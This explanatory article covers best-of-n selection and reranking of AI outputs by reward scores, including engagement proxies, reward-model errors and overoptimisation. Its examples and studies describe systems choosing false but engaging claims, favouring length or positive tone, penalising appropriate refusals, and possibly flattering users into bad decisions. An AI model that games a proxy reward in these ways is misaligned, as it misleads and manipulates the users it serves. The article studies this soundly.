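# Choosing AI outputs by a single reward score, and the harms of optimising for engagement alone

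## How picking the highest-scoring candidate works

In best-of-n selection, a computer system gathers n possible outputs, gives each one a score, and shows a person the output with the highest score. The outputs can be chatbot replies, article headlines or social media posts. The method is simple, and an engineer can add it to almost any product that already produces outputs.

The outputs a system shows depend on what its score measures. If the score tracks accuracy, the system will tend to show accurate outputs. Many companies instead score outputs by predicted engagement, meaning measurable user activity such as clicks, replies and time spent. Engagement data are easy to collect because people produce them by using the product. But a click is at best indirect evidence that an output helped anyone, and a system that selects for clicks alone does not select for truth or anything else the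 score leaves out.

### The procedure

The possible outputs are the *candidates*, and whatever supplies them is the *generator*. For a chatbot the generator is a language model, a program that writes text one piece at a time with some randomness, so that the same prompt can lead to a different reply on each run. A *reward function* turns a prompt and a candidate into a number, the reward. Best-of-n then takes four steps:

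1. Take the prompt x (for a chatbot, the conversation so far).
2. Draw n candidates y₁, …, yₙ independently from the generator.
3. Compute the reward r(x, yᵢ) of each candidate.
4. Return the candidate with the highest reward and discard the rest.

Some researchers call this rejection sampling. *Reranking* is the broader term for ordering any existing set of candidates by reward; best-of-n keeps only the first. Since only the order matters, doubling every reward or adding ten to each doesn't change which candidate is chosen.

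In a hypothetical example, a user tells a companion chatbot that she saw an octopus at an aquarium. The system generates four replies and scores each with a reward function that predicts how likely she is to answer.

| Candidate reply | Predicted chance of an answer | False claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A remark that octopuses are interesting | 0.41 | No |
| The fact that an octopus has three hearts | 0.48 | No |
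| A question about what the octopus was doing | 0.55 | No |
| A claim that octopuses live for eighty years, and a question about whether this one looked old | 0.62 | Yes |

The system shows the fourth reply. Most octopuses die within about five years, but the reward function has no term for accuracy, so the error doesn't lower the reply's score. Accuracy is an *unscored property* here. If the system had picked one of the four replies at random, the average chance of an answer would have been 0.515, and the user would have read the false claim one time in four. Picking the highest-scoring reply raises the chance to 0.62, but it also means the user sees the false claim every time the system chooses from these four candidates.

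The procedure does not directly select for falsehood, though. The fourth reply won because people find it hard to ignore a startling claim with a question attached. A true reply about the three hearts might have won if it had included the same question. Researchers have to measure, for each product, whether the most engaging candidates are also less accurate or more hostile.

### How strongly selection acts

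One measure of selection is the *win rate*, which is how often the highest-scoring of n candidates scores higher than a single fresh draw from the same generator. Suppose that the score is continuous, so that ties never happen. If we draw n + 1 candidates and set one aside at random as the fresh draw, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh draw therefore has the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1), and the best of the other n beats it with probability n/(n + 1). In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that the win rate cannot exceed n/(n + 1) in the general case, because ties count as half a win and can only lower the rate. Since the win rate is based on reward scores, a rate of 80% does not mean that people would prefer the winner 80% of the time.

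The win rate does not measure how much higher the winner scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of sixteen 1.77. If a chatbot's replies had an average score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the best of four would average about 0.58 and the best of sixteen about 0.64. Each doubling of n requires generating twice as many candidates but raises the average winning score by less than the previous doubling.

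A further measure looks at the outputs and not only at their scores. The *KL divergence* compares two probability distributions: here π, the generator's own distribution over outputs, and πₙ, the distribution of best-of-n winners. It is the average, over the winners, of log(πₙ(y)/π(y)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A value of zero means that selection has changed nothing, and a small value means that the winners still look, on the whole, like the generator's ordinary output. For best-of-n the divergence is at most

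log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Highest possible win rate | Expected maximum, normal scores (standard deviations above the mean) | KL divergence at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 2.07 | 2.50 |

The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Replace each score by its rank u in the generator's distribution, running from 0 for the worst possible output to 1 for the best. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use the same transformation, and point out that u is simply the probability that a fresh draw would score lower. For one fresh draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which equals log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of n draws that last average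 is −1/n, and the formula follows. (The average of u itself is n/(n + 1), the win rate again.)

This derivation requires a continuous score, but researchers had long treated the resulting formula as exact for language models, including Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a generator has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad one only when all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, yet the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. The formula is close to the actual divergence when every possible output is improbable and n is modest, as with long free-form replies. It is less accurate when the generator has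 few distinct outputs. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the actual divergence at around twenty candidates.

### Where the score comes from

For some tasks, a reward function can be a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. No such rule exists for judging whether a summary is good or a conversation is enjoyable, so developers train a *reward model*, which is a reward function learned from data.

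One source of data is comparisons. Human raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two hidden rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

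Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. To build the model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. This calculation uses only differences between rewards, so the data do not fix the scale's zero point, and a reward of 2 may mean different things on different prompts. This does not matter for best-of-n, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

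Reward models of this kind make errors that matter when a system picks the highest-scoring candidate. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the labels were noisy. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

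The other source is user behaviour, which needs no raters. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji, called a "Love Reaction", on a chatbot's message. Each training example held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and a label of 1 or 0. Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team raised the share of positive examples to 10% in a training set of one million. This inflates the predicted probabilities but in principle doesn't change their order, and selection depends only on the order. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar classifiers for Meta's social chatbots. One, p(continue), predicts whether the user will carry on the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, which is nearly the same as the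 score in the octopus example.

A model trained on users' behaviour learns whatever drives that behaviour. Users seldom react warmly to refusals, and Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave low scores to entirely appropriate ones. Filtering the training data barely helped. They concluded that using the score alone would put too much weight on a narrow quality, mostly positive tone.

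### Selection compared with training

Best-of-n selection does not change a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour. It acts only after the model has written its candidates, so an operator can apply it to a model they cannot retrain, quickly replace the reward function, or switch selection off.

Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, uses the same reward model to change the language model's weights. The language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable in future. Developers normally subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, which discourages the model from drifting into strange text that scores well. After training, the model needs to generate only one output per prompt, whereas best-of-n skips this training but generates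 n outputs for every prompt.

Picking the highest-scoring candidate developed alongside reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted better summaries of Reddit posts. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which took about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. As a simple alternative, they sampled between 8 and 512 summaries from the model they had started with and kept the one with the highest reward. They used the resulting summaries as material for further comparisons and to study overoptimisation, in which stronger selection keeps raising the score while quality falls.

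A year later, best-of-n outperformed reinforcement learning in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which used a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. Nakano and colleagues first trained the model to imitate people doing the task, then tried to improve on it with each method, using the same reward model for both. Human judges preferred the highest-scoring of 64 answers to the imitation model's single answer 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement learning model's answer to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-n alone. The comparison was not quite even, since generating 64 answers takes far more computation than generating one. Nakano and colleagues also suggested that best-of-n suited their task because the system could visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits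 had been useful.

Best-of-n remains in use, and Jacobson and colleagues (2026) describe it as a widely used way to spend extra computation when a model answers. It is often tested on mathematics. The experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) use a model that scores the reasoning to pick one solution out of 8 to 128. Other variants listed in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) run a knockout tournament between pairs of candidates, or avoid a separate reward model by estimating quality from the generator's own confidence. Theorists had argued that best-of-n makes poor use of its samples. Sriraman and Block (2026) reply in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for achieving a high win rate, and that the earlier verdict came from measuring expected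 reward instead.

Selection is also used during training. Han and colleagues drew four candidates per prompt and updated their model on the selected one. Nie and colleagues scored replies to real user traffic and trained each new version of the chatbot on a fresh set of selected replies, a practice called rejection fine-tuning. Training on selected outputs changes the model's weights, so the effects of the score persist after selection stops.

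### Engagement as the score

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement as a set of behaviours that users produce during normal use of a platform, and that someone believes to correlate with value to the user, the platform or another party. That belief can be wrong. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post out of anger, or click on it only to find out what it is about.

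Clicks, purchases, replies and emoji reactions can be measured immediately, but other common measures take longer. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) uses a weighted sum of the immediate measures and three slower ones: how far people browse, how long they stay and how soon they come back. *Retention* is the share of users who are still active a given number of days after they first used a product. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14.

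Companies generally care more about late measures such as retention, but best-of-n needs a score for each candidate, and it is hard to tell which of last week's forty replies brought someone back. They therefore often use a quick reaction instead. Han and colleagues justified using the heart emoji partly by its modest correlation with retention. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts. The heart is a *proxy* for retention, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of what is wanted, and retention is itself a proxy for whether the product is any good to the person using it.

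Social media platforms rank feeds in the same way, except that people produce the candidates. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes a simplified design in which moderators and software first remove posts that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts the pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates for one user. A ranking model predicts how likely that user is to share each candidate, linger on it or react in other ways, and combines the predictions into one score, typically a weighted sum. The user sees the highest-scoring candidates. Most platforms also use signals other than engagement, such as the credibility of a source, and many reorder the results for variety.

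Unlike a chatbot, a feed keeps many high-scoring candidates instead of one. Its candidates are also not independent draws from a single generator, so the win rates and divergences in the table above apply only loosely to feeds.

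## When choosing by one score is computationally feasible

No computer can score every possible text. If a language model chooses from 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each of 100 positions, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible replies, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹. Best-of-n avoids this search by scoring only the few candidates a generator produces. This is practical only if the generator produces a good candidate often enough and each candidate takes little compute to generate and score. The score also has to apply to one candidate at a time, and designers need plenty of data on the outcome they want it to predict.

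### How many candidates it takes

Suppose each draw has probability p of being good by the operator's standard. All n draws fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance reaches 0.95 when n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Chance that one draw is good | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one | Draws for a 99% chance |
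|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When only 1% of replies are good, a batch of four contains at least one good reply 4% of the time, and a batch of sixteen does 15% of the time. Even then, the reward function has to rank that reply first. Common features are much easier to select for. If a quarter of a chatbot's replies made a startling claim like the one about the octopus, 68% of batches of four would contain at least one such reply.

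Theorists express the same requirement as *coverage*, meaning how much probability the generator gives to the outputs one hopes to find. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), whose main theorems concern the damage done by errors in the reward model, defines a coverage coefficient. It is the average of π\*(y)/π(y) over outputs y drawn from π\*, where π\* is the distribution of outputs one would like to have and π is the generator's distribution. A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the only output one wants is a reply to which the generator gives a probability of 1%, the coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100, which is also the average number of draws until that reply appears.

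Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied whether a better learning method can make up for a poor generator. They analysed a simplified class of language models, roughly those in which training adjusts only the last layer, and counted separately how many outputs the learner draws and how many of those someone has to rate. They concluded that a learner with poor coverage can manage with few ratings but still needs many draws. In the worst case, the number of draws is at least of the order of the coverage coefficient (here the largest value of the ratio, not its average), up to a ceiling that depends on how heavily the learner penalises drift from the starting model.

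Their proof uses a problem with only one good reply. The learner can either search through the model's possible settings, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of features, or keep drawing replies from the starting model until the good one turns up. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It draws many replies but uses ratings only for pairs that differ enough from those already rated, so it needs more computation but fewer ratings.

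Choosing by score can require many draws even when the reward function is perfect. Sriraman and Block construct cases with such a reward function in which the desired distribution makes no output more than M times as likely as the generator does. In these cases, any procedure that can only draw outputs and score them needs roughly M draws to come close to the desired distribution's win rate.

### The exponential cost of strong selection

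Best-of-n can return an output y only if y is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times π(y), the probability of getting y in a single draw. Selection can therefore multiply the probability of any output by at most n. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection changes each output's probability, so it cannot exceed log n. Reaching a divergence of D nats therefore takes at least e^D draws.

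The tighter bound given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, raises the requirement to about e^(D+1) draws. By that bound, one nat takes 7 draws, two nats take 20, three take 54, five take 403 and ten take about 60,000. Each further nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. These are minimum figures, and a generator with few distinct outputs may never reach the target. Beirami and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 draws can give very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence, which corresponds to at most 5.9 nats.

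Best-of-n repeats this computation for every message, whereas reinforcement learning can shift a model's replies just as far with one round of training. Best-of-n therefore suits mild selection, but it needs a lot of computation to produce replies that the generator almost never writes.

### Memory and waiting time

A GPU can write sixteen replies in parallel, so drawing them need not take sixteen times as long as drawing one, but its memory limits how many it can write at once. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) put practical values of n, the number of replies, between 4 and 128. They estimated that matching the best training methods might take between 1,000 and 60,000 replies, and therefore dozens or even hundreds of GPUs.

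One way to reduce the computation that best-of-n needs is to abandon weak candidates early. The system starts with a large batch, for example 5,000 replies. Whenever the GPU is about to run out of memory, the reward model scores the unfinished replies and the system drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. This works because early and final scores are correlated. In one example with 1,000 replies, applying the best possible score cut-off after 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens without losing the reply with the highest final score, though nobody can know that cut-off in advance. On a standard set of test prompts, ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the reward that this method reached on one, with similar waiting times.

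Early rejection may work better for some scores than others. Reward models usually learn from complete replies, and an unfinished reply can still change direction. If people answer a chatbot mainly because its message ends with a question, a system that scores the first half of each message may reject the one that would have scored highest when finished.

Varying n by prompt also reduces computation. Easy prompts need few candidates, so a controller can stop as soon as further draws look unlikely to help. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Compared with always drawing sixteen samples, the controller used 29.7% fewer with the model Phi-3-medium, but only 14.4% fewer with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

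In a live chat, if the system draws one batch of candidates, checks their scores and then draws another, the user waits for both. Jacobson and colleagues point out that some adaptive methods save computation only by sharing a fixed amount of it across many prompts known in advance. For a single live prompt, one such method generates as many candidates as ordinary best-of-n and takes twice as long. Jacobson and colleagues' own method draws at most two batches and sets the size of the second based on what the first contained.

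### One winner or a whole feed

Once the scores exist, finding the highest of n scores takes n − 1 comparisons. Choosing ten posts out of a hundred is almost as easy if the value of a feed is the sum of the posts' separate scores, because the best ten posts are then the ten with the highest scores. A computer can sort a hundred numbers in a tiny fraction of a second.

Sorting posts by their individual scores may not give the best feed when the value of one post depends on the others. For example, a second video of the same goal is worth less than the first. A system would have to score every possible feed to be certain of finding the best one. There are 100 × 99 × … × 91, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, ways to choose and order ten posts from a hundred, so this would take about 2,000 years at a billion feeds per second.

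The usual shortcut is *greedy selection*. The system picks the post with the highest value on its own, then the post that adds the most value to the first, and so on until the feed is full. Choosing ten posts from a hundred this way takes 955 evaluations.

Greedy selection of k posts achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value if an empty feed has a value of zero and the reward is *monotone* and *submodular*. Monotone means that adding a post never lowers the total. Submodular means that a post adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. The guarantee holds because, at any stage, adding all k posts of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the best value. At least one of those posts must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is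 at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best value, which is less than 1/e.

Suppose a feed has room for two posts and its value is the number of different topics it covers. Post P covers topics 1, 2, 3 and 4, post Q covers 1, 2 and 5, and post R covers 3, 4 and 6. Greedy selection takes P first, and then either of the others adds one topic, for a total of five. Q and R together cover six. The greedy feed has 83% of the best value, above the 75% that the proof guarantees for two posts.

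The guarantee doesn't hold if two posts are worth more together than apart, like the two halves of a story, or if adding another angry post makes the whole feed worse. It also covers only which posts to include, not their order. A platform can avoid the hard problem by scoring posts separately and then adjusting the order for variety, but it then has no guarantee about the feed as a whole.

Conversations have a similar difficulty, spread over time. With four candidate replies at each of ten turns, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of replies, before counting the different things the user might say in between. Scoring each reply by its immediate effect reduces this to forty scores. But scoring replies one at a time may miss effects that only a series of replies has, such as gradually flattering someone into a bad decision.

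### Selecting piece by piece

A language model writes in sequence, so a system can also select while the model is still writing the reply. Suppose that a good reply needs ten good sentences, and that each sentence independently has a one-half chance of being good. On average, one whole reply in 1,024 is good, and the system would have to generate 3,067 replies, or 30,670 sentences, to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the system could recognise a good sentence immediately, it could generate eight versions of each sentence and keep a good one. It would then have a 96% chance of producing a good reply after generating 80 sentences.

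Foster and colleagues describe this gap in terms of coverage. If the desired distribution makes each step up to twice as likely as the generator does, it can make a whole reply of H steps up to 2ᴴ times as likely. They prove that the computation a learner needs can depend on the smaller, stepwise ratio under an additional assumption about the form of the best model.

To choose partway through a reply, the system needs a score for unfinished text. In *controlled decoding*, a second model called a prefix scorer estimates the reward that the finished reply will receive on average. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied the scorer block by block in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The system draws K continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and repeats. The user can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-n must finish every candidate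 before showing anything.

When the reward was the length of the reply, choosing among 6 continuations per block matched choosing among 50 whole replies. The blockwise method did not match best-of-n for helpfulness and harmlessness, or for the quality of summaries. One likely reason is that the prefix scorers were less accurate, agreeing with human preferences on 63% of test pairs of finished replies, compared with 71% for the ordinary reward model. A related method in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) scored several qualities at once and aimed to raise whichever was lowest. With 4 continuations per block of 16 tokens, it beat the best of 16 whole replies on that lowest score.

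*Sequential Monte Carlo* develops N partial replies, called particles, in parallel. At each step, the language model extends all of them and a scorer rates the results. The system then draws N particles at random from these, with chances proportional to how much each one's score has risen, so it tends to copy promising beginnings and drop poor ones. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) bounded the distance between the method's output and the distribution it aims for. For a given scorer and generator, the bound is proportional to H/√N, where H is the number of steps, so a reply twice as long needs four times as many particles to keep the same bound.

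They also compared sequential Monte Carlo using 32 particles with choosing the best of 32 whole solutions, running each method 100 times on each Math500 problem. Sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. But their theory did not explain this success well. Scorers that did worse on the theory's measure often gave more correct answers, perhaps because they eliminated wrong beginnings more harshly.

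The longer the reply, the more accurate a scorer of unfinished text has to be. The score of an unfinished reply should equal the average score one step later, and the Bellman error, ε, is the largest proportional departure from this. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that in the worst case any method needs on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) operations to sample reasonably close to the target over T steps. Leaving out constant factors, a 100-step reply needs more than 500 billion operations if the error is 50%, but about two if it is 1%. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the computation needed for sequential Monte Carlo grows only with the square of T.

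Stepwise selection therefore saves the most computation when a good output depends on many separate steps and a scorer can evaluate each step early, as is often the case in mathematical reasoning. It is poorly suited to a joke whose value lies in its last line. It is also poorly suited to headlines and posts that people have already written, because the system has nothing left to generate.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

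The system chooses an output before the user can click, so the reward model has to predict the click from past cases. In principle, it could predict in the same way whether someone will still be using the product a month later, but it would have fewer examples to train on. Someone who receives forty replies in a week provides forty examples of whether they answer, but only one of whether they stay.

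A designer could attach that single outcome to all forty replies, but the model would then learn mostly which users tend to stay. That knowledge can't help best-of-n rank the candidates, because they are all replies to the same user at the same point in the same conversation. Only the effect of the reply itself can change the ranking, and one reply out of forty probably has very little effect on whether the user is still there a month later.

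The smaller the effect, the more data a designer needs to detect it. In the octopus example, users had a 48% chance of answering the fact about three hearts and a 55% chance of answering the question about what the octopus was doing. An A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups different versions and compares the outcomes, would need about 800 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the same two replies led to one-month retention of 30% and 30.1%, the test would need about 3.3 million users per group, and the designer would have to wait a month for the results.

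At one heart per thousand messages, it takes about 100 million messages to collect the 100,000 positive examples in Han and colleagues' training set. A large platform can easily do this, but it cannot collect 100 million careful answers about whether a conversation left someone better off, because wellbeing isn't recorded automatically. The platform has to ask, many people will not reply, and the answers also depend on sleep, work, money and the rest of a person's life.

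Designers therefore look for a *surrogate*, a quick proxy for the slow outcome. Ideally, the surrogate captures the whole effect of the choice, so that among people with the same surrogate value, the later outcome doesn't depend on which candidate they saw. Correlation with the outcome isn't enough. The heart emoji correlates with retention, but this may be only because people who already like an app both leave hearts and come back. In that case, choosing replies to win hearts would keep nobody longer. Whether the user answers could be an even worse surrogate, if the false claim about octopuses made the user more likely to answer today but less likely to trust the chatbot next week.

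A company can still use a slow outcome, such as retention, to choose between reward functions. It can run two side by side for a month and keep the one with the better retention, while each scores individual replies by quick reactions. The company then doesn't have to trace retention to particular replies, but it can make only a few such comparisons a year, whereas a click model trains on millions of labels.

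### Does feasibility push designers towards short-term engagement?

Some designers describe this pressure. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* identifies as a central difficulty that ordinary supervised learning usually has no target to learn from when the goal is long-term engagement. Han and colleagues similarly used the heart emoji as a stand-in for retention. In both cases, the designers wanted an outcome that takes time to appear and had to work around the lack of a label for each item.

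Measures that are easy to count can also be tempting where no company profits from them. Mudgal and colleagues first used reply length as the reward because they wanted a clear, noise-free measure, although few people want a chatbot that simply talks for longer. This was a laboratory test and they later used better measures, so it is weak evidence about products.

But designers can work around the difficulty. The 2019 paper on long-term engagement used reinforcement learning to credit earlier recommendations for later events, such as return visits. The goal was still engagement, only over a longer period.

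Selecting for engagement takes no less computation than selecting by other quick measures. Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries with a reward model trained on people's judgements of quality. That model can score each candidate separately as soon as the text exists, and it works with the same best-of-n procedure. Feasibility helps explain why designers prefer a score they can learn from today's data to one that needs next month's, but not why they choose clicks over judgements of quality. Cost and revenue are more likely explanations, because users supply clicks for free while companies have to pay raters, and many companies earn more when people use their products more. A company that wanted to select for accuracy would have to pay people to check facts, but once it had a reward model, picking the highest-scoring of four replies would take no more computation than it does now.

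## What happens to everything else as the number of candidates grows

Suppose a company scores its chatbot's candidate replies by the predicted chance that the user will answer, and then raises the number of candidates, n, from 4 to 400. The reward model may overestimate that chance for some replies, so that the winners draw fewer answers than predicted, and perhaps fewer than before. This is a *scoring error*. Even if the reward model predicts answers perfectly, the winning replies may become less accurate because the score leaves out accuracy. This is an *omission*.

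Most research on best-of-n is about scoring errors. It has produced several remedies, which either make the score more accurate or make selection less aggressive. Neither kind adds a property that the score leaves out, so the property can still be missing after all of them are applied.

### Scoring errors: a gain that rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how large this effect is for language models. Using human raters would have required a very large number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,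 on most of those labels. They then picked the replies that a smaller model scored highest and checked their gold scores.

As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The average gain in gold score fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how steeply the gain rises at first, and β sets how fast errors eat into it. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The whole gain is gone at twice that d, or four times the divergence. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would be 0.64 standard deviations at n = 4 and 0.90 at n = 16. It would peak at 1.00 near n = 147 and fall back to 0.66 by n = 60,000.

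Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. The curve still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the small model gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Of a hundred, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a sentence about tornadoes, which had a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the answer it scored highest was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. A single question therefore need not follow the average curve.

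Ordinary noise in the score can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as quality does, half of any apparent gain is real on average. The winning reply is worse than its score suggests, but drawing more candidates still improves it. For quality to fall, the errors have to be worse among the highest-scoring replies. Gao and colleagues think this happens because strong selection finds replies unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

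Those experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much selection a given amount of data can support. In their simplified theory, true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The gain over an average reply is then at most

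σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further selection adds nothing to this limit and risks exploiting errors.

In their experiments, the best gain achievable at any n up to 8,192 grew roughly in line with √(log M) as they raised M from 600 to 300,000. This growth is slow, since 500 times as much data increases √(log M) by only 40%. With the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

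### How a small average error does large damage

A reward model can score nearly every reply correctly and still make best-of-n selection fail when n is large. Suppose 10% of a generator's replies are good and worth 0.9 each. The rest are worth 0, including the one reply in a thousand that is confident nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense at 1 and every other reply correctly, so its mean squared error is only 0.001. But the highest-scoring of n replies is good only if the n replies include at least one good reply and no nonsense, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ.

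| n | Winner is good | Winner is nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 44 | 95% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Up to 44 candidates, the main benefit of drawing more is a better chance of finding a good reply. Beyond 44, almost every batch contains one, and extra draws mostly increase the chance of selecting nonsense.

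Huang and colleagues built a general theory of this trade-off using three quantities. The reward model's error, ε², is the average of (r̂(y) − r\*(y))² over the generator's own replies, where r̂ is the reward model's score and r\* is the true reward. *Regret*, their measure of failure, is how far the chosen reply's average true reward falls below that of the desired distribution π\*. The coverage coefficient, C, is high when the generator rarely produces the desired replies.

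Their first result limits every method that works by drawing replies and scoring them. For any such method, and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least

¼√(C·ε²).

If the only good reply has a probability of 1%, C is 100. With a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is ¼ × √(100 × 0.0025), or 0.125. No amount of computation removes this loss, because ε² averages over ordinary replies. The reward model can be badly wrong about rare replies, which may include the ones we want, without raising its average error much.

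For best-of-n itself, they prove an upper bound on regret. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, it is

C·log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²),

provided that n is at least of the order of C·log(1/ε). The first term covers the risk that no candidate is good enough, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers errors in the score, and it grows. Its form follows from a fact in the previous section: best-of-n can multiply the probability of any reply by at most n. The average squared error among winners is therefore at most n times the average among ordinary replies, or n·ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that.

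The two terms balance when n is about (C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 280 candidates. At 10,000 candidates the second term alone reaches 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n loses about √(n·ε²), apart from logarithmic factors, so the weak guarantee is not just the result of a weak proof. They show that even with the best n, regret can be of order ε^(2/3), while the limit for all methods is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, more than four times ε. Best-of-n comes close to the limit only if the desired distribution makes no single reply much more likely than the generator does. An operator may have no way of knowing at what n the decline begins, especially since this can differ from prompt to prompt.

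Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n by how often the reply it picks beats an ordinary one. They find that best-of-n can still exploit errors by that standard, and they propose a variant that provably does not.

### Selecting less aggressively

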